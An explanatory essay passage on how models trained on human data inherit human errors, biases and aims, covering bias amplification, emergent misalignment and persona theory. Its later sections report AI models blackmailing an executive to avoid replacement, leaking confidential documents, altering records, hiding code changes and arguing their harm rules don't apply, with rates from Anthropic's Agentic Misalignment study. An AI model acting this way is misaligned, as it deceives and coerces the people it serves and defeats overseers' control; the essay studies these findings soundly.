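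The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In their view, better players have fewer careless errors to remove, and they lack knowledge that still better players have. In support of this, they found that moves in the stronger players' games were less varied. They could only measure this in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is reasonable but not firmly established.

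### When people know different things

A copy can also beat its teachers in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with invented facts, so that a language model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. They simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, had the experts write short paragraphs, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on those paragraphs.

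In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and their mistakes were independent. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common. When the model sampled its answers instead, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

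Real people often share the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each gets 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that copies this text gets 84% on both subjects (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even if it samples its answers. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

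This is probably a large part of why a language model can discuss more subjects than any of the people it learned from. The advantage depends on people mostly not writing about subjects they don't know. If the lawyer wrote as much about cryptography as the cryptographer did, the model would be right 60% of the time, the same as either of them.

A model may also be able to combine facts known by different people. One expert might know which city somebody was born in, and another might know which country the city is in. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can work out which country the person was born in if it learns the general pattern of linking two facts instead of memorising each combination. This extends what the experts could do, although every fact still came from one of them.

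### Moves that nobody plays

A model meant to predict people accurately fails if it removes their mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built Maia, a set of chess programs that predict human moves. Each program learned from players in one narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Maia predicts about half of the moves that people at its level make, including many of their mistakes. Stockfish plays far better chess but predicts those moves less well, because it looks for the best move and people often miss it.

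AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, shows the same difference between predicting people and winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two neural networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

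A vote among human players can't choose a good move that none of them would consider, however many games are in the record. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues regard the success of their chess models as evidence that errors had been removed, not that the models could find solutions beyond human experts. The self-taught Go player didn't have this limit, because it could try an unusual move and find out whether it led to a win.

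Bail decisions have a partial substitute for winning, which is whether defendants return to court. That is why the model that predicted crime could improve on the one that predicted judges' decisions. In translation, removing noise may be the largest improvement a developer can get without first deciding what makes a translation better.

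## When the copy keeps human error

Averaging removes noise from people's decisions, but it leaves in place any error that they share. Suppose a school's selectors score applicants on their exam results but take 15 points off everyone in group B, which makes up half the applicants. The score of an applicant with exam result m is then

score = m − 15b + noise

where b is 1 for group B and 0 for everyone else, and the noise typically moves a score by about 10 points. A developer fits a linear model to the past scores. If the two groups have similar exam results, the model will estimate the deduction at about 15. With 50 applicants from each group, the estimate is typically off by about 2 points, and with 5,000 from each by about 0.2. A larger record therefore gives a more exact copy of the bias.

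Deleting the group label only partly helps, because other details reveal the group. Suppose 90% of group B and 10% of the other applicants have foreign-sounding surnames. The selectors took an average of 13.5 points off people with such surnames and 1.5 off everyone else, so a model without the label learns to deduct 12 points for the surname. Group B then ends up 9.6 points behind on average, almost two-thirds of the original gap. If the model also uses place of birth, and this is an equally good clue that adds information beyond the surname, the gap grows to 11.7 points. The model also treats people outside group B with foreign-sounding surnames worse than the selectors did, because it deducts points for the surname.

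Removing noise can make the effect of the bias larger. Suppose applicants need 70 points for an interview, and two applicants have exam results of 80, but only one is from group B. The selectors would interview the group B applicant about 31% of the time and the other applicant about 84% of the time. A copy that keeps the selectors' bias but not their noise would never interview the group B applicant and would always interview the other. Removing noise can also help members of group B. One with a result of 90 goes from a 69% chance of an interview to a certain one.

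### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications, then wrote a program to mimic their decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and make the process more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, report that by 1979 the program's gradings correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which decided who got an interview.

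The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman lowered it by 3 points on average. The program's close match with the panel was no evidence that it was free of such penalties, because if the panel was biased, a program without them would have matched it less well.

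Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the deductions by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier describes passing the office of an administrator, William Evans, who was entering an application. Collier asked Evans to make the applicant a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score became 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse."

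Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. On 25 February 1988, the commission published its findings that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

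Lowry and Macpherson partly defend the program, saying it was "not introducing new bias" but only reflecting what the selectors already did. IEEE Spectrum goes further, arguing that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had put its discrimination into code. There is good evidence that the problem extended beyond St George's. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, schools still accepted applicants from ethnic minorities less often, by a factor of 1.46. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, so surnames seem to have influenced human selectors as well as Franglen's program.

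The code made the bias easier to prove, but people still had to look for it and object. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. A senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong with it. Franglen had assured the committee that the rules came from past admissions and would have only marginal effects. Changing the applicant's race and sex and running the program again finally exposed the deductions. This test is hard to run on a human selector, who may remember the first form, but it works on any model, including a neural network whose rules nobody can read.

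The program also applied the same deductions to every applicant, whereas before, someone might have been lucky enough to get a less prejudiced selector. The commission recommended that no single person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection, which is hard to reconcile with giving a whole stage to one program.

### Gender that the source leaves open

Translators often have to state a person's gender where the original doesn't. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, give the example of "I am happy", which in Italian ends in "contenta" for a woman and "contento" for a man. A translation system has to pick one, and it may not pick consistently. In one of their examples, the Italian version of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" uses a feminine form in the first half and a masculine form in the second for the same person.

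*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured which gender models choose by default. The researchers took English sentences about people in various jobs, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and had three related models translate the sentences into Italian. Among translations that showed a gender, 85% were masculine for both Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, and a version with extra training on translations. The figure was 75% for a third version, which developers had also trained to follow translation instructions.

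The researchers then tested sentences in which the English does give the gender. They used pairs that differed only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. The first two models did so for about 13% and 12% of pairs, and the third for 37%. The third model was more accurate than the second for women (52% versus 23%) but less accurate for men (73% versus 78%).

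These were fairly small models, and the sentences came from an artificial test set. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019), which introduced the set, warned that such sentences might add biases of their own. But the masculine default isn't limited to small models. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* found it in both systems across several languages, although ChatGPT offered an alternative more often.

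Some of this default to masculine forms comes from the recorded translations, and some may come from how the system uses them. A human translator often knows from the rest of a document whether an engineer is a man, so the recorded translations depend on information that a system translating one sentence doesn't have. If 80% of the engineers in the record are men, a system that always outputs the most probable form will translate every engineer as a man.

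This could partly explain why Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found more male pronouns than job statistics would predict. They used Google Translate to turn sentences such as "he/she is an engineer" from 12 gender-neutral languages into English. Another explanation is that the training text misrepresented who does which job. Farkas and Németh (2020) support this explanation in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They translated sentences about jobs from Hungarian and found that Google's pronouns matched Hungarians' views of which jobs were masculine or feminine more closely than they matched the people who held those jobs.

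### Popular falsehoods

People also write down things they wrongly believe. If 60% of the recorded answers to "Do humans use only a tenth of their brains?" are yes, a model that always gives its most probable answer will get that question wrong every time.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested for such errors, which they called imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. They tested several models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This makes sense if the false answers come from the training text, because a larger model learns that text better, including its misconceptions.

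The researchers' choice of questions exaggerated the result for the largest version of GPT-3. They selected about half of the questions by testing drafts on that model and dropping most of the ones it answered correctly. But larger models also did worse in the other model families, which were not used to select questions.

Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 mostly supports them. Before further training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the earlier GPT-3.5, but training on people's ratings improved its score a lot. The report also shows that a larger model isn't necessarily less truthful.

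Later scores on the test call for some caution. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on its multiple-choice version without using the questions, because features of the wrong options gave them away. Evans and colleagues then released a version with two options for each question. This criticism applies less to the main results from 2021, because they came from answers the models wrote themselves.

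### Faults that later training adds

The faults described so far come from the people whose decisions were recorded. But chatbots are usually trained further after they learn to predict text, and that training can introduce new faults.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. Some were about whether to break a moral rule for the greater good, and others set self-interest against the interests of a group. People often prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting, which is called omission bias. In the moral dilemmas, this bias was stronger in the models than in the people.

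The models also tended to answer "no", a bias that people mostly lacked. As a result, the models' advice could change depending on whether the researchers asked about leaving a meeting or staying in it. In everyday dilemmas that the researchers adapted from Reddit posts, the wording of the question made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

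To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model, trained only to predict text, didn't have them, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from training the model to be a good chatbot, even though one of them looks like an exaggerated human fault. However, this comparison covers only one family of models.

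Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two different collections of instructions and answers, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared the later training data, so the researchers concluded that biases mainly come from the original training on text.

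The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Itzhak and colleagues also report scores for the two base models and their original instruction-trained versions. One score, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures whether a believable conclusion affects how a model judges a valid argument. It was close to zero for both base models, but after instruction training it rose to 0.50 for T5 and fell to −0.32 for OLMo. Instruction training can therefore make a bias appear, while pretraining affects which biases appear and in which direction.

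More recent models still have biases of this kind, but a preference for "no" can have several causes. A model answering a yes-or-no question might favour a particular word, the option printed first or last, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by varying the wording, order and labels of the options across 1.35 million trials with ten models, and found at least one such bias in every model.

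With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91, on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible bias towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which the usual test of reversing the question couldn't detect. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, those decisions agreed well with their ratings on a numerical scale. At least some of the apparent bias therefore comes from the form in which the models have to answer.

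The answer format doesn't explain all amplification. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o's judgements of competence depended more on people's faces than human judgements did, including on a nine-point scale. Some of this difference could be an inherited bias with less noise, as when the copy of the selectors never interviewed the applicant from group B.

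### What each remedy requires

A developer could correct the records before training. With the selectors' scores, the developer can include the group label when fitting the model, so that the model links the 15-point deduction to the label instead of to surnames. The model can then score every applicant as if they were outside group B, which removes the deduction. This requires knowing each applicant's group, so the commission recommended that medical school application forms ask about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson noted the irony of protecting minorities by identifying them.

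Somebody also has to decide how much of the gap is error. In the study of the 1990 applicants, those from ethnic minorities did worse partly because they had lower qualifications and applied later. A school might reasonably count qualifications but not the date of the application. Lowry and Macpherson accepted that some overseas doctors didn't speak English well enough to practise. But they rejected this as an excuse for St George's, because everyone who applied through the standard form would have had good English, a fact that nobody could have learned from the selectors' past scores.

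Correcting translations raises a similar problem. Prates and colleagues assumed that a system should show no more inequality than society does, so they accepted translations that made most engineers male if most engineers are men. A developer who wants equal numbers, or wants the system to offer both forms, would correct the same record differently.

Choosing better demonstrators avoids editing their decisions one by one. If three selectors deduct 5, 15 and 25 points from group B, a model of their average deducts 15, while a model of the first deducts 5. But the first selector might also be careless about exam results. A selector who drew lots would have no bias against group B but would ignore exam results entirely. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point about language models in the title of *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.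 The developer needs some standard for a good selector, and agreement with the other selectors can't be that standard when they share the bias.

The third option is to add a measure of outcomes, for example by predicting which applicants will become good doctors instead of which ones the selectors would interview. As with defendants whom judges jailed, the applicants the school rejected have no outcomes to learn from. Outcomes can also contain the same bias as the decisions. Lowry and Macpherson describe a study of doctors who passed the membership exam of the Royal College of Psychiatrists in 1981 or 1982. By 1984, four times as many overseas as British graduates were still in registrar posts, a training grade below consultant. A model that used promotion to measure success would learn to mark overseas applicants down again. Choosing a better measure means deciding what makes a good doctor,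 which gives the model an explicit goal.

Developers can detect copied false beliefs by checking whether the model's answers are true, but only as far as the people checking know the truth. Raters who believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains will reward the model for agreeing. Manna and colleagues point out that when the English gives no clue to a person's gender, there is no correct Italian form to check against. The moral dilemmas have no agreed answers either. Cheung and colleagues showed that a model gives contradictory answers when the wording changes, but a developer who wants to fix this still has to decide which answer the model should keep.

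## Human drives and characters in language models

Admissions scores record single decisions, but the text that language models learn from also shows people pursuing aims, as when they bargain, flatter, lie or try to keep their jobs. To predict such text well, a model needs some representation of what these people want.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue this story sensibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate "personas".

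The model's training rewarded only accurate prediction, so it has no career ambitions of its own. But if a developer connects it to an email account and it predicts the emails an ambitious colleague would write, it will send them.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions. A developer can turn it into a rough assistant by formatting the input as a conversation and having the model write the assistant's next lines. In one early version, researchers put 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model then predicted that the assistant would keep being helpful.

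Developers now also use post-training, the further training that makes a model a better assistant. According to the persona selection model, a theory of what post-training does, a model learns during its original training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. In this theory, post-training then refines one of these personas, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character.

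The theory distinguishes the Assistant from the network that produces its lines. The Assistant can have beliefs and goals in the same sense that David does in the story. Whether the network has beliefs and goals of its own is a separate question.

### Insecure code and broad malice

The theory predicts that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

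Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI with 6,000 coding requests and found the same effect after training on bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

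Training on insecure code reduces alignment more in some models than in others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) scored models' answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but was 94 after training on secure code. Three other models' scores fell by 25 to 36 points after training on insecure code.

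According to Marks and colleagues, code with unrequested security holes is evidence about whoever wrote it. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer accidentally leaves such a hole in 1% of programs, while a malicious one puts them in 50%. After one insecure program, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two, to 96%. A malicious character would also give malicious advice about money.

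If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both honest and malicious programmers would have written it, so the probability of malice would stay at 1%. This matches the original experiments, in which insecure code with an educational framing didn't cause the effect (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

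Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removed it before testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but the broader misconduct almost disappeared. An instruction about subtle errors in the model's code also worked, while a similar one that didn't mention errors failed.

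The technique doesn't depend on good or bad character, though. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This explanation is compatible with the persona account but doesn't require it.

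Two of their other results are harder to explain. Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused emergent misalignment, although such a taste is poor evidence of malice. Even models trained with the protective instruction could show broad misconduct when told after training that they write insecure code.

### Changing the character or breaking it

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation in its subtitle, that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing safety training can't be the whole explanation.

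They also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. About 200 harmless training examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This suggests that the training had made an existing character more prominent, which is easier to reverse than new learning.

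Costa and Vicente argue that training a model on insecure code also makes it worse at playing other people. They had models play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they played the same person repeatedly. If only the Assistant had changed, the model should have remained able to play other people with as much subtlety. But secure code had some of the same effect, so part of the deterioration comes from narrow training of any kind.

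### Blazers, paperclips and bad arithmetic

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Marks and colleagues report that when a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might naturally write this, though nobody would reward an assistant for it.

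Some of the Assistant's behavior also comes from fictional machines. Researchers wrote the start of a passage of reasoning in which Claude Opus 4 warned itself not to reveal its secret goal, and they left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from stories in which an AI takes over the world. Post-training is very unlikely to have taught it that goal.

Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Features that researchers find in a base model usually represent similar things after post-training. Another group found a direction in this activity that tracks how strongly a model is playing the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that representations of emotion are as detectable in base models as in instruction-trained ones. Marks and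 colleagues caution that current methods may be better at finding features that models reuse than new ones.

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't seem human. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. They suggest that the network was trying to play a coherent character and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and strange behaviour can be explained as a bad performance of one.

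### Whether anything else has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. On one view, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask but has its own alien goals and could drop the mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

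An intermediate idea is that the network has a router, a simple mechanism that picks which persona to use. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The second system deceives users even though neither character lies, so checking whether the characters are honest would not reveal the deception.

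The evidence doesn't settle the question. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide whether the Assistant solved a dice problem (heads) or wrote a program to poison a city's water (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message and report how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

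The Assistant wasn't speaking in that text, so its preferences had affected more than its own lines. This could mean that the network itself has those preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or that post-training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes, as the operating system view holds. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) fits the second reading somewhat better. It reports that post-trained models can recognise their own writing while base models can't, and concludes that any "self" a model has is the Assistant. Neither finding rules out a hidden planner that could take over later.

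### Copying people who want to survive

Even if a language model has no goals beyond those of the character it plays, that character may be dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a model trained to imitate people picks up their aims as well as their skills. People sometimes deceive others to achieve their goals, and most want to stay alive and keep their freedom. A model trained on almost everything people write learns to continue the text of all sorts of people, and the context determines which sort it imitates.

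The goals don't have to appear in the prompt. A model may infer that a certain kind of person would have a certain goal, and then write what that person would write to achieve it. Developers try to ensure the context brings out a benevolent character, but they can't anticipate every context. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI that imitates a person with ordinary human flaws could do far more harm than the person could, because many instances of it can run at once and it can draw on more knowledge than anyone has.

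This is a good argument that copying people doesn't guarantee good conduct. It is weaker as a prediction of what a particular assistant will do, because human text also describes many people who accept losing a job without deceiving anyone. A stronger prediction would require evidence about which people a model imitates under pressure.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI that oversees a fictional firm's email. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex could learn from the emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex with a different system that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. Alex could also infer that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody could overrule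 Kyle in time.

The researchers then varied Alex's reasons for misconduct. In one version, Alex was not told to pursue any particular goal, and its replacement had the same goals as Alex. In another, Alex was safe from replacement but could advance its assigned goal by leaking confidential documents to a rival firm. Each figure below comes from 100 attempts.

| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only a threat | Leaking documents, with only a goal conflict |
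|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and there was only one leak. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

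If the models had copied a human fear of death, the threat to their survival should have been enough on its own to make them break the rules. It was enough for Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4.1 never broke the rules when only its survival was at stake, though it did so readily when it had a goal to serve. Bengio and colleagues' argument therefore fits some of these models much better than others. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a later study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 produced coercive messages with no goal conflict and no imminent threat, so self-preservation can't explain those messages.

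The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave and removed the easy alternatives. They also note a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. An affair mentioned in a short set of emails looks like something that will matter to the plot.

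In another test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The higher rate is a reason for concern about real deployments. But the model may still have been continuing a story, because characters in thrillers also believe their situation is real.

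### Where the blackmail came from

This behaviour has at least three possible sources. The models may have copied human drives, they may have copied machines from fiction, or later training may have rewarded something that led to blackmail.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) takes the first view. It treats blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining between unequal parties, which is common in the politics and business that people write about. On this account, a model that blackmails Kyle extends a human pattern to a new case. But people also write at length about why blackmail is wrong, and the account doesn't explain why the model would blackmail Kyle instead of acting on those objections.

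Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour the second in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's own investigation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools that an AI uses to send emails or run programs. They believe this left a gap, so when the model read Kyle's emails, it treated them as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in its original training about how an AI behaves in such stories.

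Their first piece of evidence comes from a related test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was relying less on the character that safety training had shaped. The result doesn't show whether the character that replaced it came from science fiction or from human behaviour.

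Next they trained a base model on new stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it general chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less than one trained without them. In a larger version, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. So text about AI characters can change an assistant's behaviour. This is only indirect evidence that earlier stories caused the problem, because new stories could reduce misbehaviour that had a different cause.

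A more direct test is to remove such text before training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch and asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of risky situations, each with one good and one bad option. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained with most text about AI removed. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs to the ordinary text raised the rate from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

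A model that guessed would choose the bad option 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect guessing. The drop to 31% is better evidence that writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed technical and safety writing as well as fiction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stories. After the same post-training, the model with good examples still did better than the ordinary one, at 9% against 34% when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The effect of the bad examples didn't last, and the model with those examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one.

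Against the third explanation, Kutasov and colleagues point out that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, when faulty rewards should have raised it. However, they tested this on tasks aimed at preventing harm, so the result is good evidence that safety training didn't reward blackmail, but weaker evidence about rewards for other work, such as coding.

Rewards can teach misconduct in general. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding bad answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow rules against causing harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. It learned to answer nearly as often as a model without the earlier training, and before answering, it usually argued that its rules didn't apply.

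The best-supported account of the blackmail is therefore that Claude's safety training didn't cover this kind of situation, and that writing about AI shaped how the model responded. It may not be possible to separate the influence of fictional machines from that of human drives, because people wrote the machines. For example, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected, which is a very human motive.

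### Showing the model why

Kutasov and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem also tested how much a model can learn from demonstrations. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

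A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which was not itself tempted, gave thoughtful advice. The persona selection model would predict this, because giving good advice to somebody else is evidence of good character. Ignoring an opportunity for blackmail is weaker evidence, since a character might do that without objecting to blackmail.

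Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5's score shows little because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Later models had no such training, so their scores are more informative. But in 2026 Anthropic reported other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

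### Predictors and imitators

All of this assumes that a system trained to predict people comes to resemble them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that it needn't. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The page's author could easily produce the list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that predicts the page from left to right is given the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes, which is very hard.

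Predicting text is therefore harder than writing it. It is also harder than being any one person, because the model has to predict everyone who wrote something. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising for a system that learned to do this to think the way humans do.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes the network that assigns probabilities to the next word from the process of sampling text from those probabilities. People call both GPT, and the commenter thinks the sampling process is rightly called a simulator. The network may need superhuman knowledge to get the probabilities right, but the text it produces still follows the patterns of the people it predicts.

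Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to drawing any conclusions from the training task. It argues that a human brain predicts what it will sense next at the same level that an AI predicts the next word. We don't describe people's thoughts as nothing but sense prediction, so we shouldn't describe an AI's as nothing but next-word prediction.

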